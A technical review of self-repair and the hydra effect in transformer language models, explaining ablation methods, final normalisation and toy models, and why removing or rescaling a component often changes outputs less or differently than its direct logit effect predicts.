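# Self-repair and the hydra effect as obstacles to predicting the effects of rescaling language model components

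## Rescaling a component and predicting what follows

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a language model make up some of the loss after a researcher removes or weakens an earlier part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of it in *The Hydra Effect*. They found that when they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more. Self-repair matters because researchers usually learn what a part of a model does by changing it and observing the output. If the rest of the model compensates, the output can change much less than the part's own contribution suggests.

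### How a transformer adds up its prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

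Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head computes weights that set how much it takes from each position (how strongly it "attends" there), then adds up transformed versions of the information it takes. The heads in a layer do not depend on each other, and their outputs add, so each head can count as a separate term in the sum.

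A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each neuron reads the residual stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream. A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or one neuron.

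After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream by its size, a step called final normalisation. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

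Researchers often measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. In a much-studied test, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", so the difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, report an average difference of 4.31 over such prompts for Pythia-410M, a small open model with 410 million parameters. A difference of that size makes the right name about 74 times as probable as the wrong one. Subtracting the logits cancels anything that raises both equally, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference over a single logit or probability.

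### The scale factor and the simplest forecast

Because the stream is a sum, each component's share of the score is easy to compute. Write o₁, o₂ and so on for everything that went into the stream at the final position, σ for the size that final normalisation divides by, and u for the unembedding direction of "Mary" minus that of "John" (with the normalisation's learned weights folded in). Then

score = (o₁ · u + o₂ · u + … ) / σ

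and the term oᵢ · u / σ is the direct effect of component i, in logits. Much of the literature calls it direct logit attribution. As McGrath and colleagues point out, the score is linear in the outputs only so long as σ keeps the value it had in the normal run.

Now multiply one component's output by a number s, the scale factor, and let the model run on. At s = 1 nothing changes; s = 0.5 halves the component, s = 2 doubles it and s = 0 removes it. Plotting the score against s gives the response curve. If every later component and σ stayed exactly as they were, the curve would be a straight line:

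score(s) − score(1) = (s − 1) × direct effect

That is the simplest forecast, and it requires only one run of the unmodified model. It goes wrong because rescaling a component changes the residual stream that later components read, which changes their outputs and σ. The total effect is the change in the score when the later components and σ are allowed to change.

The total effect of removing a component can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. A head that mainly supplies information to other heads may have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues found in the early layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. The forecast therefore makes sense mainly for components that push towards an answer at the final position, where the model computes its prediction. For most prompts and layers, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect,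 rather than larger, as one might expect if removal did extra damage in later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the discrepancy into a definition:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits on the correct token. Removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere in the model have restored three fifths of the loss.

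This accounting does not show where the 0.3 came from. Later heads, MLP layers and the final normalisation can all contribute to it. The figure can also exceed the direct effect, in which case the model does better without the head. When the figure is negative for a head that was helping, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components got worse because they had relied on the head.

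The same subtraction works at any scale factor, but its sign needs careful interpretation above s = 1. If doubling the head should add 0.5 but adds only 0.2, the formula gives −0.3 because the rest of the model damped a gain rather than repairing a loss.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation is the general name for knocking a component out, and researchers do it in three main ways.

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, so it is the point s = 0 on the response curve. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) object in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for most components.

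Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what was specific to the current prompt.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. A single replacement gives a noisy result, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

Strictly, only zero ablation corresponds to a value of s, but the other two ablations also have graded versions. If r is the replacement and o is the normal output, the graded version feeds the model r + s × (o − r), so s = 0 is the full ablation and s = 1 is the untouched model. In all three cases, an ablation experiment measures only the point s = 0 on a longer curve.

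Setting a neuron's activation to zero may not make it neutral, as the experimenter intended. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) pair each true statement with a false twin and record a neuron's activation on both. On their scale, +1 is its activation on the true statement, −1 is its activation on the false twin, and 0 is halfway between, where the neuron carries no information about which statement it is. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one (invented numbers). The halfway point is 2, so an activation of zero is −2 on the scale, well past the false twin's −1. Zeroing this neuron therefore produces a strong signal for the wrong answer. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zero would be exactly neutral.

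Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts a value that misleads later components because it belongs to a different input or fits no input at all. They searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage to estimate how much spoofing contributes. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the median component's damage under the best constant was 11% of its damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. For a typical component on this task, most of the damage measured by the standard methods therefore does not come from lost information. This makes a measurement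 of self-repair hard to interpret without knowing which ablation method was used.

### Three questions about one curve

A response curve can depart from the simple forecast in three ways, and they are easy to confuse:

- Is the response smaller than the direct effect predicts?
- Is it curved, so that half the change in the component does not give half the change in the score?
- Does what holds for turning a component down also hold for turning it up?

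The effect of rescaling a component can be much smaller than predicted and still be linear in the scaling factor. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that, in reaction, adds −0.7x. Zeroing the first also brings the second to zero, so the logit loses 0.3x instead of x. If the first component is instead scaled by s and the later one stays proportional to it, together they add 0.3sx. The slope is 30% of the predicted one at every value of s, so one measurement of it is enough to predict exactly the effects of halving, removing or doubling the component.

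The head in the earlier example has a direct effect of 0.5 logits. The table gives the change in the score for two invented ways a model might respond to changes in that head. In the first, later components offset 60% of any change in the head. In the second, a backup component does nothing until the head drops below half strength, then makes up an amount that grows steadily to 0.3 logits at full removal.

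| Scale factor | Forecast from direct effect | Proportional offset | Backup below half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Removing the head gives −0.2 in both cases, so removal alone cannot distinguish them. With the backup, however, halving the head does more harm than removing it, and doubling it has exactly the forecast effect. The local slope, which is the slope of the response curve at s = 1, also differs between the cases. It is 0.2 under the proportional offset and 0.5 with the backup. A gradient calculation gives this slope without removing the head, but it does not detect a backup that starts only when the head is reduced to half strength.

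A component's effect on later units can be nearly linear over one range and curved over another. On a true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that later units responded almost linearly while the earlier neuron's activation stayed within its natural range, but their response levelled off beyond it. How curved the response looks therefore depends on how far the experimenter changes the activation.

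*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that scaling a component up has an equal and opposite effect to scaling it down. Floro and Benedetto studied two or three heads per model that help to link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to the people it belongs to. They scaled the part of each head's output that carries this link by factors from 0 to 3. In four of their eight models, the link kept strengthening as the factor increased. Removing the heads' contribution weakened the link by 12 to 23%, while doubling or tripling it strengthened the link by only 5 to 11%. If the effect were linear, doubling would have strengthened the link by as much as removal weakened it, and tripling by twice as much. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the link weakened substantially at a factor of 3. Floro and Benedetto did not compare these changes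 with direct effects, so their results show that the effect is nonlinear but not that self-repair made it so.

### Why researchers rescale components

One purpose of rescaling a component is to test an explanation. If a few heads produce a behaviour, scaling them up or down should change it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines why models at different stages of training follow a cue in the prompt to different degrees. Its test multiplies attention to the cue until one version of a model matches the other. When only the heads identified by the explanation were scaled, behaviour in one model family, Tulu, did not move towards the other version at all, and in another, OLMo, it closed less than half of the gap. The paper infers that cue-following depends on more than those heads. That is a fair reading, but the results could also arise if the heads did matter and later components offset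 the change, and the output alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The problem is milder when the goal is only to list which components matter. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup makes important heads look less important but usually leaves them visible. For example, if later components restore 0.7 of a head's contribution, the remaining 0.3 is still a fairly large effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the degree of repair varies a good deal from head to head, so the list is less reliable for borderline components. An error of 70% is also too large to ignore when the goal is to measure the size of an effect.

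Rescaling is also used for steering, which means changing what a model does without retraining it. Floro and Benedetto report gains of 1 to 3 percentage points on questions that call for cultural distinctions when they set the scale factor between 2 and 3. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) scaled selected heads by a factor below 1 after fine-tuning had failed to shift a model's disposition, and reports a negative result. Self-repair is one possible explanation, but the method may also have picked the wrong heads. In one of the two models, the heads that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones most sharply had nearly the same average activation direction for both.

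Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which can weaken components without removing them. Gupta and colleagues quantised ten heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude setting. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. A forecast based on the direct effect would have predicted about three times the actual harm.

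The opposite mistake, trusting a small model to predict how a large one will respond, is more dangerous. Removing enough heads to take 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each model left Pythia-410M slightly better off than before, while Pythia-12B, about thirty times its size, lost roughly 0.38 logits.

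## How compensation would shape the response, in theory

How far a forecast misses depends on how the output of later components changes with the scale factor. Take a head with direct effect D, and write c(s) for what all later components together add to the score when the head runs at scale factor s. Leaving final normalisation aside for the moment,

score(s) − score(1) = (s − 1) × D + c(s) − c(1)

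The simplest forecast assumes that c never changes. If c does change, Rushing and Nanda define the self-repair at scale factor s as c(s) − c(1). Removing the head reveals c(0) − c(1), but the effect of doubling it depends on c(2) − c(1). Neither value can be calculated from the other, so any link between them must come from how the later components work.

### Two toy models of complete compensation

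McGrath and colleagues describe two toy systems in which removing a component has no effect at all. An input u sets the component's output x, so that normally x = u. A later part reacts to it, and the output of the whole system is

y = x + f(x, u)

In the system called erasure, f = −x. The later part cancels whatever the component writes, so y is 0 both before and after removal. In the system called self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value, u, and jumps to u when x has any other value, so y is u both before and after removal. Removing the component therefore can't show whether its contribution reaches the output, as it does under self-repair, or is cancelled, as it is under erasure.

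In this report's terms, f is an opposing component in the erasure system and a backup component in the other system. Both systems show self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's broader definition, because the component being removed has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero. They call the erasure version "anti-erasure" because removing the component also removes the erasure.

The toy backup gives odd results if applied literally at partial strength. Halving the component makes x = 0.5u, which triggers the full backup of u and gives y = 1.5u, so weakening the component raises the output by half. Doubling it gives y = 3u. McGrath and colleagues wrote the model to describe removal, and it works for that case, but it needs a rule for intermediate values to predict the effects of rescaling.

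Several rules for the later part's compensation, f, match the original toy model both at normal strength and at removal. One is f = u − x, which adds or subtracts whatever keeps y at u. Another is f = max(0, u − x), which fills a shortfall but ignores an excess. If the component doubles, y stays at u under the first rule and rises to 2u under the second.

### Three partial responses

Compensation in real models is usually incomplete, so in the examples below it offsets at most 70% of a change, the figure Rushing and Nanda use to illustrate erasure. The head has a direct effect of 1 logit in every example.

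*Proportional opposition.* A later component writes −0.7s, as in that illustration, so the response curve is a straight line with slope 0.3.

In the backup case, a later component writes 0.7(1 − s) when s is below 1 and nothing when s is 1 or more. Removing the head (s = 0) makes the backup write 0.7, so the score falls by 0.3. The backup writes nothing when the head is doubled (s = 2), so the score rises by the full 1.0.

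*Opposition with a floor.* A later component writes −0.7 × max(0, s − 0.5), where s is the head's strength. This is −0.35 at normal strength. It shrinks to zero as the head falls to half strength and stays there below that. Removing the head therefore lowers the total by 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Above normal strength the opposition keeps growing with the head, so doubling the head's strength adds only 0.3.

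The table gives the change in the score from its value at s = 1.

| Scale factor | Direct-effect forecast | Proportional opposition | Backup | Opposition with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| 2 | +1.00 | +0.30 | +1.00 | +0.30 |

An opposing component can be expected to have a floor, because once it has stopped opposing, it cannot compensate any further by opposing less. Gupta and colleagues report a similar case in Pythia-410M. They removed ten heads that retrieve the right name, one after another, and tracked the copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that earlier components already favour. The suppression fell towards zero and was almost gone by the tenth removal. Removing heads one by one is different from scaling a single head down,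 but the limit is of the same kind. The toy example puts the floor at half strength only to make the bend easy to see.

If compensation opposes the direct effect proportionally, the local slope predicts the resulting change exactly at every scale factor, while the direct effect overstates it by a factor of more than three.

With the backup, the direct effect correctly predicts the result of any increase in s but is wrong for any decrease. The curve has no single slope at s = 1, because the slope is 0.3 just below that point and 1.0 just above it. A real backup would probably come in more gradually. The gradient at s = 1 would then be between 0.3 and 1.0, which is too steep for predicting the effect of removing the head and too shallow for doubling it.

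With the floor, the local slope of 0.3 is right for doubling and halving, but for removal it predicts a loss of 0.3 when the true loss is 0.65. Underestimating the loss is the more worrying error for anyone who wants to know how much damage a deletion will do. The direct effect overestimates it, predicting a loss of 1. Below half strength, the true loss lies between the two predictions.

### Looking at the later component

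A researcher can also distinguish opposition from backup in these examples by recording what the later component writes in the normal run. The proportional opponent writes −0.7, while the backup writes nothing. But this measurement doesn't determine the shape of the response curve. Suppose the opposition has a ceiling instead of a floor, so that the later component writes −0.7s up to s = 1 and stays at −0.7 however strong the head becomes. Removing the head still lowers the total by 0.3, and doubling it now adds the full 1.0. This opponent's response curve is identical to the backup's at every scale factor.

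A component that opposes a head in the normal run may not produce any self-repair either. It does so only if its output depends on what the head wrote. Rushing and Nanda point out that an earlier component could drive both the head and the opposing component, with no causal link between the two. In that case, the opposing component still writes −0.7 after the head is removed, and the model loses the full 1.0.

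Backups are even harder to spot in advance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in an intact model. The two can have the same activation and the same derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and removing either one alone can have no effect. They differ only after the main component is removed. The proof shows that such cases can exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Because they can exist, no general method can guarantee finding every backup by examining components one at a time in the intact model.

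### How final normalisation compensates

Compensation can occur even if no later component reacts, because final normalisation rescales everything else in the residual stream when one head changes.

Rushing and Nanda work this out for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel. No other component reads that head's output, which leaves normalisation as the only possible source of repair. Let S be the size of the stream in the normal run and S′ its size after the change. The new logit is the old one plus the change in the head's direct effect, all multiplied by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives

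change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The direct effects here use the original size S, and the logits are relative to their average over the vocabulary. The second part of the formula is close to the simple forecast. The first part multiplies the whole logit by a small number. The whole logit is usually far larger than one head's direct effect, so the result can be about as large as that effect.

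Take a token with a logit of 15 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it. Suppose removing the head shrinks the stream slightly, so that S/S′ = 1.02. Then

change in logit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The forecast was −0.5. A 2% change in the size of the stream has hidden more than half of the loss. Now suppose that doubling the head enlarges the stream, so that S/S′ = 0.98:

change in logit = −0.02 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.30 + 0.49 = +0.19

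The mechanism that reduced the loss also reduced the gain. If the ratio on removal were about 1.034, the logit would not change, and with any larger ratio the model would do better on this token without the head.

The effect is weaker when the score is a logit difference, because normalisation then rescales only the gap between two tokens. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a ratio of 1.02 increases a gap of 10 logits by 0.2. At the same ratio, a gap of 4.31, the average for Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John prompts, grows by less than 0.09.

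In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much treating the size as fixed changes the estimated effect of a head. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the direct effect at fixed size with the change they got by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the size. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect. In a version of the model they fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the discrepancy vanished, as follows from the algebra. The 49% figure covers all heads on ordinary text, including many with small effects, so it can't be used to correct the estimate for a particular head.

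### When the stream shrinks and when it grows

Write h for the head's output and p for everything else in the final stream. If the later components do not react, the squared size of the stream at scale factor s is

|p|² + 2s(p · h) + s²|h|²

Removing a head's output h from the residual stream lowers the stream's squared length by 2(p · h) + |h|², where p is the rest of the stream. The stream therefore shrinks unless h opposes p strongly enough for 2(p · h) to cancel or outweigh |h|². Rushing and Nanda suggest that such opposition is rare for a head with a large direct effect, because other components are probably promoting the same token and their outputs tend to align with the head's.

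Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. The lower rate for resample ablation makes sense, since the replacement has its own length and direction. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation shrank the residual stream by around 5%. In the worked example, that would raise the logit by about 0.26 instead of lowering it. Rushing and Nanda also saw zero ablation raise the correct logit in Pythia-160M even where the head's direct effect had been to increase it.

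Under the formula, doubling the head raises the stream's squared size by 2(p · h) + 3|h|². If removing the head shrinks the stream, doubling it must raise the squared size by at least as much as removal lowers it. The ratio of 0.98 in the example is close to the mildest damping possible when removal gives a ratio of 1.02.

This guarantee no longer holds once later components react. An opposing component that writes more as the head grows can cancel some or all of the added length, and other components may change in directions unrelated to the head's output. The stream may also not grow if h points strongly against p, but in that case removing the head would have made the stream longer.

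Measurements by Ahmad and colleagues show that the final stream can grow or shrink, depending on the model. They took the neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict and moved their activation on a true statement towards, and then beyond, their activation on its false twin. At the false twin's value, the size of the final stream was within about 2% of normal in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. At four times that distance, it was about 12% larger than normal in Qwen and 8% larger in Gemma, but 14% smaller in Llama. The argument about removal does not apply here, because this intervention replaces a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it.

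### A response curve from normalisation alone

The ratio S/S′ changes with s, so normalisation makes the response curve nonlinear as well as flatter. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 1 of it, and the head's output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream and one fifth as long. If later components do not respond, the logit changes as follows.

| Scale factor | Size of stream relative to normal | Change in logit |
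|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | −0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 1.06 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 1.14 | −0.13 |

The curve flattens soon after s = 1, peaks near 1.8 and then falls. By s = 3 the token's logit is lower than it was at normal strength, even though the head's direct contribution to that logit has kept growing. The direct effect overstates both the loss from removing the head and the gain from doubling it. The local slope, about 0.42, understates the loss and predicts almost three times the true gain.

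If a head's output lies along the residual stream, rescaling it lengthens or shortens the stream without changing its direction. This has no effect on the logits, because normalization divides by the stream's size and undoes the change. Baroni and colleagues note that derivatives vanish in this case. The head can still have a clear direct effect even though its local slope is zero.

### Very large scale factors

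Since normalisation discards the length of the stream, a component can influence the logits only by turning the stream towards its own output. There is a limit to how far it can turn. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, gives the formula for a write at right angles to the stream it joins. If g is the size of the write divided by the size of that stream, the cosine of the angle between the combined stream and the write is

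alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

For small g, the alignment is nearly equal to g, so doubling the write nearly doubles its influence on the stream's direction. The alignment is 0.71 at g = 1, where the write is as long as the stream, 0.89 at g = 2, and only 0.97 at g = 4. In the example above, g is 0.2s, so the stream points mostly along the head's output when the head is scaled to ten times its normal strength.

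Liu injected the output directions of single neurons into the residual streams of models with six architectures, and the measured alignment matched the formula to two decimal places. The formula is trigonometry, so the match confirms that these outputs start out almost at right angles to the stream. This was not true of every neuron, as one in Llama-3.1-8B began with an alignment of 0.36.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add a fixed vector to the residual stream at every position and let later layers respond. They prove that as the vector's strength grows without bound, the logits approach finite values that depend only on its direction. Each later layer normalises its input, so what it adds stays bounded while the vector keeps growing and eventually dominates the residual stream. The same reasoning applies to scaling one head's output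 at the final position, except that this output depends on the prompt. In the right-angle example, the token's logit falls from 15 to about 10.9 at s = 10 and approaches 5.1 as s grows. Later components could change the logit at finite s but not its limit.

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise an MLP layer's output before adding it to the stream. Liu points out that this limits how far a single neuron can move the stream, however high its activation. In such a model, multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 is not the same as multiplying its final contribution to the stream by 10.

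Plotting probabilities instead of logits can itself bend the response curve, so a peak in a probability curve is not evidence of compensation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse a simplified model without normalisation or later layers, in which every logit is exactly linear in the strength of the added vector. They prove that the probability of most tokens still rises to a peak and then falls, because the logits of a few other tokens rise faster.

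### Why removal leaves up-scaling open

The effect of removing a head does not determine the effect of doubling it. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. If later components oppose the head in proportion to its output, doubling it would add 0.3. If a backup acts only when the head is removed, doubling it would add the full 1.0. Normalisation could also produce the 0.3 loss without any later component compensating. For example, if the logit is 15 and the head's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the loss is 0.3 when removal shrinks the stream by just under 5%. Doubling that head would lower the logit by 0.85.

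Removing the head on more prompts does not distinguish proportional opposition from a backup. Suppose that on every prompt later components restore 70% of what the head contributed. A plot of the amount restored against the head's direct effect will then be a straight line with slope 0.7 in either case. The plot shows that compensation at removal grows in proportion to the direct effect across prompts, but not how compensation changes with the scale factor on any one prompt.

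Partial removal helps to find a floor, because if there is one, the score falls faster at low strengths than near s = 1. It cannot distinguish proportional opposition from the backup, because their response curves are identical from s = 0 to s = 1. The curves differ only above s = 1, so predicting the effect of scaling up requires either measuring the response there or knowing independently how the later components respond to an increase.

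## Removing layers and heads on factual prompts and ordinary text

Two studies give the most detailed measurements of how much of a removed component's direct effect the rest of the model restores. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from one model as it completed factual statements. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. Both studies tested only full removal, and the models are now several generations old.

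### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a set of factual statements that stop just before the fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

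Except in the late layers, a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to the loss from removing it, and it was usually the larger of the two. To find out where the missing loss had gone, the researchers read every layer's direct effect before and after an ablation:

1. Run the model normally and record the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer.
2. Replace one layer's output with its output on another prompt, let the model run on, and record all the direct effects again. Do this with 15 alternative prompts.
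3. For each later layer, subtract the normal direct effect from the new one.
4. Add up these differences. The sum is the compensatory effect.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Layer | Normal direct effect | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 18 (removed) | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Attention 20 | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| MLP 21 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| MLP 24 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

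The compensatory effect is 1.4 logits, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0 if final normalisation stays fixed.

One of the study's real examples looks much like this. Removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. It also shrank the effects of many MLP layers, including those that normally pushed the logit down. Only the increase in attention layer 20's contribution is the hydra effect in the narrow sense. The weaker downward push from the MLP layers is a release, which McGrath and colleagues describe as a reduction in erasure.

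Over the full set of prompts, the amount of compensation depended on the removed layer's depth. Early layers had almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers had little after them that could restore it. For layers in between, the direct effect predicted the compensatory effect well, with the best linear fit at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. When a middle layer was removed, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. The slope of the fit was below one at every layer past layer 13, so removing these layers still lowered the logit, but by much less than their direct effects suggested.

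The 92% measures how consistent the compensation was across prompts, not how large it was. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the direct effect on every prompt, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but the model would still lose nine tenths of that effect.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When an early layer was removed, later attention layers supplied a considerable part of the response. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response was much more predictive than the attention layers' response, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure therefore comes from a layer where the hydra effect in the narrow sense contributed almost nothing.

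This matters for scaling up, because opposition to a layer can grow as the layer's output grows, while a backup component may stay inactive. Doubling layer 23 is therefore more likely to produce a damped gain than doubling a layer that later attention compensates for, but removal experiments cannot test this.

### A straight line across prompts

McGrath and colleagues call the compensation "approximately linear". This describes a relationship across prompts, in which every data point comes from a full ablation rather than from a layer scaled to half or double strength.

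A prompt on which the layer contributes 1 logit differs from one on which it contributes 2 in much more than that layer's output, so the first isn't simply a half-strength version of the second. Later layers also read a different subject and a different question from the residual stream, and either could change how strongly they respond. Scaling the layer on a single prompt keeps the subject and question fixed.

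The experiment therefore shows that removing a component lowers the score less than its direct effect predicts, but not how the score changes when the component is kept at partial strength or scaled above s = 1. The same limits apply to Rushing and Nanda, who also compared an intact model with a fully ablated one.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing an entire layer was too drastic and that removing single heads would give cleaner results. They ran the Pythia models and GPT-2 Small and Medium on a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and used fewer tokens for other models, such as Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token.

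A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would be mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. Their main figures may not describe how heads behave on the other 98%.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit, but by less than the head's direct effect. This was true even of heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads.

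Compensation may appear concentrated in later layers partly because of how it is measured. Ahmad and colleagues point out that direct effects become less reliable further from the output, and argue that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

The results were not as clean as hoped, because the amount of repair varied so much between heads that no single percentage fits them all. It also varied between tokens for the same head. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Two showed repair on average, but with an enormous spread. For another, head 14 in layer 20, the direct effect was often large but had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate almost completely for the removal of this head.

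On some tokens the repair was larger than the original direct effect, so the model predicted the correct token better without a head that had been promoting it. A forecast based on the direct effect would have the wrong sign and size for these tokens. On other tokens there was hardly any repair, so the forecast would be about right.

The sharp contrast with the 92% at layer 23 has several possible causes. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, one kind of factual prompt and the model's top-ranked token, all in one model, while Rushing and Nanda changed all four. A layer's total output may also vary less than the output of any one of its heads, since differences between heads can average out.

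Ahmad and colleagues propose that some of the variation between tokens could also come from uneven ablation instead of uneven repair. On their true-or-false task, zero and mean ablation remove different amounts of a neuron's signal on different prompts, and the team expects the result of resample ablation to depend on the replacement prompt. This explanation is plausible but hard to check on ordinary text, where sentences have no matching false versions to measure the signal against.

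### The share from final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda split the total self-repair for each head into three parts to find out which components were responsible. They summed the changes in direct effect across all later heads, did the same for all later MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to final normalisation.

The normalisation part averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect over many layers. They warn that this figure is a sign that the mechanism exists, not a precise measurement, because dividing by the direct effect can produce extreme values. If a head contributes 0.2 logits and normalisation restores 0.5, the share is 250%. If normalisation instead makes the loss worse by 0.1, the share is −50%. To get a usable average, they capped shares at 100% and set negative shares to zero.

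The capped average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it restores all of the effect, or more, on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Rushing and Nanda point out that the second reading may be partly right, because the repair from normalisation is often larger than the direct effect. Multiplying a head's direct effect by 0.7 would therefore be a poor correction for any particular token.

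They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1 logit and the model restores 0.6, of which normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

The choice of tokens probably also raises the figure, because removing a head should reduce the residual stream's norm most on the tokens where that head's direct effect is largest.

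Later work using other measures has found that normalisation contributes less. Ahmad and colleagues report that it explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Their score is the difference between the logits of true and false answers, which normalisation affects less than it affects a single logit. Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed while removing three heads that supply the right name in the Mary-and-John task. The known backup heads normally become more important after this removal, and about 80% of that increase remained with normalisation fixed, so most of this compensation came from the backup heads themselves. Neither result contradicts the 30% figure, which is for one token's logit on ordinary text.

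### Neurons that stop opposing

Rushing and Nanda also examined individual neurons in MLP layers, which McGrath and colleagues had treated as single units. They removed head 11 of layer 10 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired most. For each of these tokens, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair.

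In most cases that neuron had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less once the head was removed, which is anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole, however, almost always promoted the correct token. Someone who looked only at the layer's total effect would see it promote the token more strongly and might take the layer for a backup, even though much of the change came from neurons inside it that were suppressing the token less.

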